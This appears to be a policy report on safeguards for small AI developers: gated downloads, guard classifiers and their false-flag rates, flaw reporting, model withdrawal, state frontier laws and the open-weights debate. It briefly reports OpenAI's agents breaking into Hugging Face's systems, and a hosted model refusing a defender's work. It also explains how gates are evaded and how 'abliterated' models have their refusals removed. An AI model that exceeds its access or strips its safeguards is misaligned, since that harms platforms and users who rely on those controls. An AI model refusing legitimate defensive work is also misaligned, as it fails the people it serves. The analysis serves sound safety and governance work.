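By default, anyone who agrees is approved automatically and gets the files at once, so the developer has a record of users but does not screen them. With manual approval, each request waits until someone accepts or rejects it, and a rejected person cannot ask again. In both cases, the developer can later block a user without notice, but this only stops further downloads from that page.

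The developer can add questions about a person's employer, country and intended use, or a checkbox for agreeing to a condition. Hugging Face offers the same options for datasets, and in its example, people must promise not to try to identify anyone in the data. The developer can also download a list of everyone who requested access, with their names, email addresses and the time of each request.

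People can give false answers on the form, for example by opening a free email account and claiming to work at a hospital. A developer whose terms rule out distribution in the EU can also block visitors from there, but Hugging Face locates visitors by IP address, so they can get around the block with a VPN.

Developers have to check applicants' answers themselves. Stanford's Shah Lab hosts several gated medical models and asks applicants for information such as whether they have valid ethics training. In *Gated Models*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the lab complained that it couldn't explain a rejection through the website. It could send a reason through the API, but the applicant's page didn't show it. A researcher who typed the wrong date on the form could therefore be rejected without knowing why.

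Checking 200 access requests a week by hand, at five minutes each, takes about 17 hours. A developer can instead set rules for approval and write a script to apply them. Meta did something similar for Llama 2, which users had to apply for on Meta's website. But a script needs reliable information to check requests against, such as a university's staff list.

Hugging Face lets a model's owner decide who can access it. One user could not get Llama 3.3 through Hugging Face even though Meta had approved them on its own site. According to a reply in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, the platform does not normally intervene. A small developer that stops answering requests therefore closes its model to new users, even if it doesn't intend to.

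### Copies outside the gate

In another forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had waited a long time for access to several Llama models. Someone suggested downloading ungated copies instead, such as those from Unsloth, a company that publishes modified versions of popular models. Anyone who did this would not appear on Meta's list of approved users.

A gate works best with few users. Suppose each approved user has a 1% chance of posting a public copy, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does so is about 82% with 20 users, but less than 1% with 500. This fits a common use described by Hugging Face, sharing an early research model before a wider release. Even a small group can leak a model, as probably happened with Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, and one public copy makes the gate ineffective against people who look for it.

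A gate with automatic approval can still be worth having. It deters some people who don't want to give their names, and gives the developer a list of people to contact about serious flaws in the model.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. The host can run the guard on a user's message before the model receives it, then refuse the message, pass it on or send it to a person for review. The host can also screen the model's reply, which helps when a harmless-looking question produces a dangerous answer.

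Llama Guard, which Meta first released in 2023, labels a message safe or unsafe and names the kind of hazard. Recent versions use hazard categories from MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, so a small team doesn't have to write its own. But if a team tests with AILuminate and filters with Llama Guard, both could miss a hazard that isn't in the categories because they rely on much the same list.

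OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a message along with rules written by the developer and uses reasoning to decide whether the message breaks them. The makers of a Yoruba chatbot, for example, could add a new local scam to the rules on the day they heard of it, without collecting examples and retraining a classifier. They would still need to check how well the model handles Yoruba.

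Reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard is as big as the larger gpt-oss, so it needs its own processor, which costs about $72,000 a year at $8.25 an hour. If the team's own model also fits on one processor, adding this guard would double the hosting bill. The smaller version would cost less.

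### Why most flags are false

Suppose the team hosts its model and receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented.

| Prompts in one day | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

Only 4.3% of the flags are correct. At one minute per flag, reviewing a single day's flags takes nearly 35 hours. Covering all seven days would take about seven people working 35 hours a week, which is more people than the team has.

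The classifier looks much better on a typical test set, where harmful prompts are far more common. If half of 1,000 test prompts are harmful, the same guard flags 450 of them correctly and 10 harmless ones wrongly, so 98% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share *p* of prompts is harmful, the guard catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is:

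*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is very small, *f* matters most. The guard in the example wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 50. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100. A small developer choosing a guard should therefore look first at the guard's false-flag rate, measured on harmless prompts from the developer's own users.

Running a guard classifier costs far less than having people review the prompts it flags. At 5,000 tokens a second, screening 100,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 5.6 hours of processor time a day and cost about $46. Paying reviewers $25 an hour to check the flagged prompts would cost $870 a day. A developer using a free classifier must therefore either pay reviewers or be willing to block some legitimate users automatically.

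Automatic blocking takes no review time, but it refuses 1,998 harmless requests a day. A nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer studying an attack would be much more likely to be refused than someone who wants a recipe. Gipiškis and colleagues note that some measures for managing risk can create risks themselves. A filter that blocks a suicidal person's request for help is one example. They also argue that deciding which risks are acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that a developer's engineers or managers should not make the moral part of that decision alone.

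### Reviewing accounts instead of prompts

A host can reduce the work by reviewing only accounts with repeated flags. Suppose the 100,000 prompts come from 5,000 people who each send 20, and the team reviews only accounts with at least three flags in a day. If false flags are independent, a harmless user has about a 0.7% chance of reaching three, so the team would review about 35 harmless accounts, which would take about six hours at ten minutes each. A person who sends 20 harmful prompts from one account would almost certainly reach three.

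The limit that makes this saving possible also misses anyone who sends one harmful prompt a day or spreads harmful prompts over many accounts. False flags also aren't really independent, because the nurse's questions tend to set off the same filter every day. So the team would have to keep a list of users it had already cleared and check now and then that their use hadn't changed.

Developers can also pass the flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate model. If that model keeps 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 95% of the false ones, the reviewers get 81 harmful prompts and about 100 harmless ones, which take three hours to review. However, the two stages together miss 19 of the 100 harmful prompts, compared with 10 for the first stage alone.

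Both methods require software that counts flags, applies rules and sends cases to a reviewer. Large platforms have built their own. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched in February 2025, maintains free versions that anyone can run. Its tool Osprey, which came from the chat company Discord, applies rules to events on a service, such as "three flags from one account in a day". Another tool, Coop, gives reviewers a queue of cases and records their decisions. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on the model gpt-oss-safeguard and runs a community where developers can compare their experience with such models.

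These tools were created because every new service had to build or buy its own safety software. But they are designed for services with accounts, logs and someone on duty. A volunteer group can install Osprey for free, but it still has to choose the rules, keep the server running and decide how long to store people's private conversations. A developer that only publishes weights has no events to feed into it.

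### What an optional safeguard is worth

A developer that publishes weights can include a guard model in the same download, enable it in the example code and explain how to adjust it. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion's image filter, which users could disable.

An optional guard still helps honest deployers, who want a safe service but may not know how to build one. A school that installs the model will probably keep a filter that already works, especially if removing it takes effort and replacing it takes more. If the guard applies rules that each deployer writes, the school can forbid sexual content while a clinic running the same model lets patients ask about sexual health.

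A filter also deters casual misuse. A teenager who wants to make a cruel joke about a classmate may give up when the application blocks the request. Others will look for a version without the filter, which somebody may already have published. The filter is therefore most effective against people who act on impulse and use whatever tool is at hand.

The share of services that keep the guard would overstate its effect, because people who intend harm can choose a service without it. Suppose 70% of services keep the guard and it catches 90% of the harmful prompts sent to them. It would stop 63% of all harmful prompts if they were spread evenly across services, but only 18% if 80% of them went to services without the guard.

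Using the guard also shifts the work of reviewing flags to the deployer. At the rates in the example, a town hall with 1,000 prompts a day would get only about 20 false flags, which one employee could review in about 20 minutes. A popular application would have the same workload as the team of five. The developer can help by publishing test results both with and without the guard, since a combined score would mislead anyone who plans to run the model without it.

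### Reporting a flaw

Someone who finds a fault in a model needs to know where to report it. At a minimum, a developer can provide a contact address that somebody checks. Models on Hugging Face also have a public comment section, which is suitable for reporting documentation errors but not for sharing a working method of getting weapons advice from the model.

The software industry's practice of reporting a flaw privately and waiting for a fix before publishing the details works well for models that the developer hosts, but less well for models whose weights have been published. The developer can use the delay to prepare a corrected version and warn deployers, but old copies will still have the flaw when the details become public. The best compromise may be a report that describes what to avoid but omits the harmful prompts.

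A team without its own system can use shared records. Gipiškis and colleagues point to AVID, an open-source database for submitting risks. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which harm occurred or nearly did. Entries in either database can reach people who have never heard of the developer, including those who run modified versions of a model, but they don't oblige anyone to repair it.

To be useful, a flaw report has to let someone else reproduce the problem. "The model gives dangerous medical advice" is hard to act on, because the developer needs to know which version the person used, what filters were on, what language they wrote in and how often the problem appeared (for example, in four of 20 attempts). The report should also name the base model, because every model fine-tuned from it may have the same flaw.

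### Withdrawing a model and warning its users

Suppose the team learns that its model sometimes prints private phone numbers from the training data. If it hosts the model, it can switch the service off within minutes and then tell its users why. If it has published the weights, it has more to do:

1. Stop new downloads from the official page, but leave a notice there. Deleting the page would also remove the most obvious place for a warning.
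2. Write to everyone on the list from the gated download, if there was one.
3. Ask people who have uploaded copies or fine-tuned versions to remove them or add the warning, and ask the platform to help with those who don't reply.
4. Publish a corrected version under a new number, so that people can tell which one they have.
5. Add the flaw to a public database, with enough detail for deployers to check their own copies.

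None of this recalls copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, as Microsoft found with WizardLM 2. But many people who run a model don't want it to leak phone numbers, and will replace it if they hear about the problem. The email addresses collected through the gate may be its most useful product, because the team can use them to warn these people. Sending a security warning should also be compatible with the EU's open-source exemption, whereas using the addresses to advertise the team's next product could put the exemption at risk.

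The contact list leaves out anyone who got the model elsewhere, and its addresses go out of date. The team must also still exist when a warning is needed. Student projects often end when their members graduate, so student teams should agree before release who will keep the list and answer reports, or ask their university to do so.

### Depending on large companies

Small developers get many of these tools from much larger organisations. Meta makes Llama Guard, OpenAI makes gpt-oss-safeguard, and ROOST's early backers included OpenAI and Google. This dependence is weakest when the developer can keep a copy of the tool. If Meta stopped work on Llama Guard, a team could keep using its copy, because Meta can't recall published weights. But the team would get no more updates, and the guard would gradually fall behind new slang and jailbreaks.

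A gate, by contrast, runs on Hugging Face's servers. The platform could change how it works, charge for it or remove it, and a small developer would have to accept the change or move. A developer that stores an unreleased model there also relies on the platform's security, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over three million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Estrada (2026) calculated that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, and concluded that Nvidia was paying mainly for the platform's position at the centre of open-source AI. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and had called concentration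 of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*).

Nvidia does not yet own Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals. Stan (2026) covered the inquiry on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The inquiry may lead to no action, and because it concerns competition, it would not necessarily settle how the platform should deal with dangerous models.

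Nvidia's promises also mostly concern competition. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a small independent tracker, lists three from the company's filing with US regulators: the platform will stay open, people will keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, and other chip makers will have support. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, added that nobody would have to use Nvidia's computing. The tracker describes this as his personal promise, but it also appears in his announcement on the company's blog.

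Huang resigned on 11 November. Delangue responded that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. The commitments in the filing still stand, but Huang's successor will decide how to interpret them.

Huang wrote in his announcement that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, but he gave no rules for gates or for removing models. Both matter to small developers. Nvidia has published more than 500 models of its own on Hugging Face, so after the purchase it would own the platform that holds the lists of people who asked for its competitors' models. Huang didn't explain in the announcement who inside Nvidia could see those lists. The promise to let people upload whatever they choose could also make removals harder. Taken literally, it would rule out taking down a harmful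 copy at a developer's request, though Nvidia may not have meant it that way.

Nvidia benefits commercially when models are easy to download, because people need chips to run them. That should reassure developers who fear that the platform will close, but it is less reassuring for those who want help keeping a withdrawn model offline. A small team can prepare by keeping copies of its weights, documentation and filter rules elsewhere. It should also regularly save the list of people who were granted access, because without it the team would have no direct way to warn them.

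## How practice differs by size and by openness

Small developers can use many of the same free tests and filters as large ones, so a lack of tools can't fully explain why their releases differ. The table compares thirteen releases. "None described" means only that the developer's account mentions no outside review.

| Release | Developer's means | Form of release | Checks before release | Outside review | Control afterwards | Stated reason |
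|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Well-funded laboratory | Weights, in four stages | Studies of credibility, bias, misuse and detection | Four research organisations | None over copies | Delay to limit misuse |
| Leahy, GPT-2 copy (2019) | Student with donated computing | Full-size model withheld | Three standard tests | OpenAI and blog readers | Full | To support a norm of caution |
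| Gokaslan and Cohen, GPT-2 copy (2019) | Students with donated computing | Weights | Standard language tests | None described | None over copies | Others could copy it too; defenders need it |
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | Volunteers with donated computing | Weights | Informal comparison with existing models | None described | None over copies | Safety research outside large companies |
| BigScience, BLOOM (2022) | Volunteers with a public supercomputer | Weights, use-restricted licence | Ethical charter, model card | Public comments on the licence | Licence terms | To open a large model to outsiders |
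| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion (2022) | Company with 4,000 processors | Hosted trial, then weights | Trial with over 10,000 users | Researchers with early access | Licence terms; full on its own service | To democratise image generation |
| Arc Institute, Evo 2 (2025) | Non-profit with Nvidia's help | Weights, code and data | Three checks for knowledge of excluded viruses | Biosecurity advisers | None over copies | To speed up biological research |
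| Swiss universities, Apertus (2025) | Universities with a public supercomputer | Weights, code and data scripts | Public safety tests, weapons questions | None described for safety | Use policy; contact list from version 1.5 | An open model that respects data rights |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Large company | Weights | Worst-case fine-tuning test | Three reviewers of the method | None over copies | Below "High"; little added risk |
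| Thinking Machines, Inkling (2026) | Start-up with $2 billion | Weights and hosted access | Misuse tests, simpler fine-tuning test | Four organisations | None over copies | Little added risk |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (2026) | Company with a hosted service | Hosted access, then weights | Hacking tests | Vetted security partners | None over copies | Two-week delay to strengthen controls |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Large company | Hosted, by user group | Capability tests, jailbreak bounty | UK AISI and bounty hunters | Full | A head start for defenders |
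| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Large company | Hosted, by user group | Hacking, biology and alignment tests | Four organisations | Full | "Critical" hacking ability |

These developers documented their decisions unusually well, so the table probably makes ordinary practice look more careful than it is. With so few cases, comparing similar pairs is more useful than averaging all the cases.

### Similar openness, different means

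OpenAI and the Swiss universities published gpt-oss and Apertus about a month apart, both under the Apache 2.0 licence. Training the larger Apertus took almost three times as many processor-hours as training the larger gpt-oss, so the universities were not short of computing power. But OpenAI retrained its model to be dangerous, wrote private test questions and recruited scientists to set the human scores, while the Swiss team mostly ran public tests. This difference is probably due more to specialist staff than to computing power. OpenAI also had more reason to test its model, because it was more capable than Apertus.

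Even a well-funded developer may not publish what it finds. Thinking Machines had $2 billion but published no scores for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index also found that IBM disclosed far more than Alibaba, though both are large companies that publish weights. A low score means outsiders can't check a company's work, but the company may still have done it.

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind *Beyond the Binary*, found similar variety when it assessed companies' safety practices in 2024. Some had robust protocols, while others had no structured framework. Meta had a framework but released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without publishing an assessment against it. The framework did not commit Meta to publish one.

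### The same developer, different openness

OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra about a year apart. It had to test what others could make gpt-oss do by modifying it, whereas it could still change Astra's safeguards after launch. The comparison is imperfect because Astra was much more capable, which would have justified more testing however it was released.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows the effect of openness more clearly, because the model stayed the same when Z.ai published its weights after two weeks, and the company's staff and budget presumably did too. The control Z.ai lost by publishing the weights therefore depended on openness, not size.

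A developer's resources affect whether it can realistically host a model instead of publishing the weights. BigScience could hardly have hosted BLOOM, but Stability AI was already hosting Stable Diffusion and published the weights anyway.

### Strategy and conviction

Leahy and the two Brown students copied the same model in the same year with the same kind of donated computing. They made opposite decisions about whether to release their copies because they disagreed about the value of withholding them. Their similar resources cannot explain the difference, and neither can openness, since that was what they were deciding.

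Meta had been the company most identified with open weights since 2023, according to the AI Central newsletter *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, but in April 2026 it released its first closed model, Muse Spark. Meta was still a large company, so a change of strategy is a likelier explanation than its size. Commercial motives can also favour publishing, as they did for Z.ai.

### What the makers of ten popular models document

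Casper and colleagues studied the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a foundation model that year. They checked the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded 2025 model for five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
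| Testing the model after tampering, such as harmful fine-tuning | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | None |

The six that mentioned training data came from Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft. Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences, while IBM wrote a whole section. Some of the six described safety work late in training rather than filtering of the original data. Late safety work gives weaker protection against retraining than filtering does.

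All six are very large companies, which suggests that size helps, but LG is also very large and is among the four that didn't mention the subject. The other three are DeepSeek, Z.ai and the academic group behind the model LLaDA. Ten models are too few to separate the effect of size from habits that vary between companies.

A developer may have run a test that its documents don't mention. Casper and colleagues give three possible explanations for missing documentation: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without writing about them, or the methods aren't good enough yet. The review excluded separate guard models, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had all published, because users can easily switch them off. It also didn't assess whether any safeguard worked. The review is good evidence that downloaders can find out very little, but it is weaker evidence of what developers did.

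Practice has changed somewhat since then. Thinking Machines reported a fine-tuning test in July 2026. Z.ai mentioned no staged release for GLM-4.5 but released GLM-5.3 in stages a year later.

### Large companies now publish weights too

In Solaiman's survey of systems announced between 2018 and 2022, large companies tended to keep their models closed, and the most open models came mainly from small groups founded to be open. By 2025 that division had weakened. Seven of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' review of the most downloaded models were very large companies, so many of the weights people use come from large developers. The review can't show how many small developers publish, because better-known developers are overrepresented among the most downloaded models.

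A company's size may now be a better predictor of which models it publishes than of whether it publishes any. OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but keep their strongest ones on their own servers. Meta seems to have started doing the same, keeping Muse Spark closed but releasing Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough for a personal device. The smaller companies Z.ai and Moonshot publish models much closer to their best. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so national conditions may matter as much as size.

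Small developers aren't reliably open either. Midjourney built its business on hosted access, and fewer than a quarter of the mostly academic biology models in Epoch AI's survey had downloadable weights.

Open-weight models are also close behind closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By June 2026, Epoch AI's general capability index put it at about four months, according to AI Central. In July, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Hedlin. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, puts the gap at about six months and thinks it has been steady for several years. These estimates are based on different tests, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

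The gap between the best models and equally capable open-weight ones limits how much time restricted access can give defenders. Selected defenders got Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would put the release of an equally capable open-weight model between August and November. The gap also weakens the link between a developer's resources and its model's capabilities. A start-up with a few thousand dollars can fine-tune weights that cost another developer many millions and publish a model only months behind the best.

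### Where three American states draw the line

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and all three use the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

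Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the shared template as a de facto national standard. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, any developer whose models people can use in one of the three states has to comply, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

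| Duty | Model below 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developer, lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short public report on the model's uses and restrictions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents (within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes (from 2028 in Illinois) |
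| Publish summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement | No | No | Yes |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | No | No | Illinois only, from 2028 |

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and barred fees that depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, not whether it should have released the model.

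The laws impose no requirements on most small developers. Training Apertus took about a fifteenth of the computing needed to reach the laws' threshold. At the Swiss team's pace, reaching it would take about 89 million processor-hours, or some $730 million at the $8.25 an hour used in earlier examples, so a team of five could not reach it by accident.

New York also exempts companies that only host other developers' models or build on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities as well. California has no such exemption for universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, though few universities could need one for now.

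Revenue is a rough measure of a developer's resources. A start-up with plenty of capital but little revenue could train a model above the compute threshold and still have only the lighter duties. It would also avoid the main fines in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which run up to $3 million and apply only to large frontier developers.

Computing power is also a rough measure of danger. Even if every processor that trained the larger gpt-oss had run at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would have been about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. OpenAI still thought the model worth testing for biological weapons risks. New York's original bill also covered distilled models, which learn to imitate a stronger model and so need less computing. The final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York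 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The laws apply to open and closed models alike, because they define deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying. But some duties suit hosted models better. Developers must report the incidents they discover, but a developer that has published its weights can't see most of what people do with them. Developers must also have a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, which doesn't help once they have published the weights.

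California's legislators knew that these thresholds might become outdated. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they say they aim to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledge that these companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A state department must review the definitions every year, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Computing power does well on all three criteria, which helps explain why legislators chose it.

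### Who should carry the duties

People who want duties to grow with a developer's means point to differences in what developers can do. If an audit costs $1 million, a company at the $500 million revenue line would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, but BigScience had no money for anything except computing. Requiring such a group to pay for an audit would stop its release and the research that depends on it. The developers with the most money also tend to train the most capable models, so rules aimed at them cover much of the danger.

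This position is weakest when a cheap model is the best in a dangerous field. The position would gain support if worst-case fine-tuning tests on a random sample of small developers' models showed that almost none added anything to what was already public.

Others want duties to depend on a model's capability, regardless of who built it. A biological attack does no less harm because the model used came from a university. Some serious harms already come from models far from the frontier, which fall below a computing threshold designed for catastrophes. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

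To apply a rule based on capability, though, a developer has to pay for tests before it knows whether the rule covers its model. The tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. After extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A university laboratory won't be able to rule out such risks either.

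A two-step rule might work, in which every model gets a cheap screening test and only those that fail it get full tests. It would support this position if researchers found dangerous models below the legal thresholds and a screening test caught them without flagging hundreds of harmless ones.

A third group wants public institutions to do much of the safety work. Safety research benefits everyone, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. Casper and colleagues note that private incentives to develop safeguards for open-weight models are limited. Sharing also saves money, because small teams can use tests such as WMDP-Bio that most could not afford to make. California's law sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

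Hedlin wants the US government to go further and promise payment to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, and Hedlin thinks it would have to offer tens of billions of dollars. This scheme would help companies near the frontier more than volunteers.

Public evaluators choose their own projects, so small developers would need some right to their help. An institute could find out whether this help affects releases by offering free testing to a random half of the small developers who apply, then comparing how often each half delays, changes or cancels a release. If the rates were similar, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

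### Whether open release is itself a safeguard

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and IBM, published a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the American frontier, prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The US government was considering action against open models at the time. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

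Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that developers lose control of published weights but argues that openness can still make AI safer. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and a breach at one of a few providers could affect everyone who relies on it. If anyone can examine a model, more people can find its flaws and build protections. Defenders also need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after a hosted model refused to help. The signatories also ask for public spending on computing and shared evaluation tools, so they partly agree with the third group.

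Anthropic replied on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, covering hacking, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. His proposal is close to the second position, and would exempt most small developers because their models are less capable, not because they have less money.

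Amodei disagreed with the letter's signatories about whether openness favours defenders. He argued that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. His argument is convincing for biology but applies less to software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, although an attacker still needs only one unfixed flaw.

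Removing safeguards from open-weight models is also common. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models that someone has modified to stop refusing requests. That number doesn't measure harm, and many of the models may be weak or near-duplicates.

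Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells hosted access to closed ones. Alexander also finds Anthropic's statement ambiguous. People in the industry expect open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so its support for harmless models might soon apply to few of the leading ones.

Alexander would wait to push for restrictions, because he expects governments to act after the first serious but limited harm, such as a billion-dollar hack, and thinks an earlier campaign would fail. He concedes that AI could improve so fast that even the first biological attack is very deadly. Waiting therefore relies on a warning coming in time, which is a safer assumption for hacking than for biology.

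Researchers could test the claim that openness protects people by comparing how quickly outsiders find serious flaws in open and closed models, and how many deployed copies get the fix. They could also track whether defenders repair more software than attackers exploit in the months after a capable open-weight model comes out. If defenders do, the letter's signatories would have a good case in cybersecurity, but they would still need separate evidence for biology.
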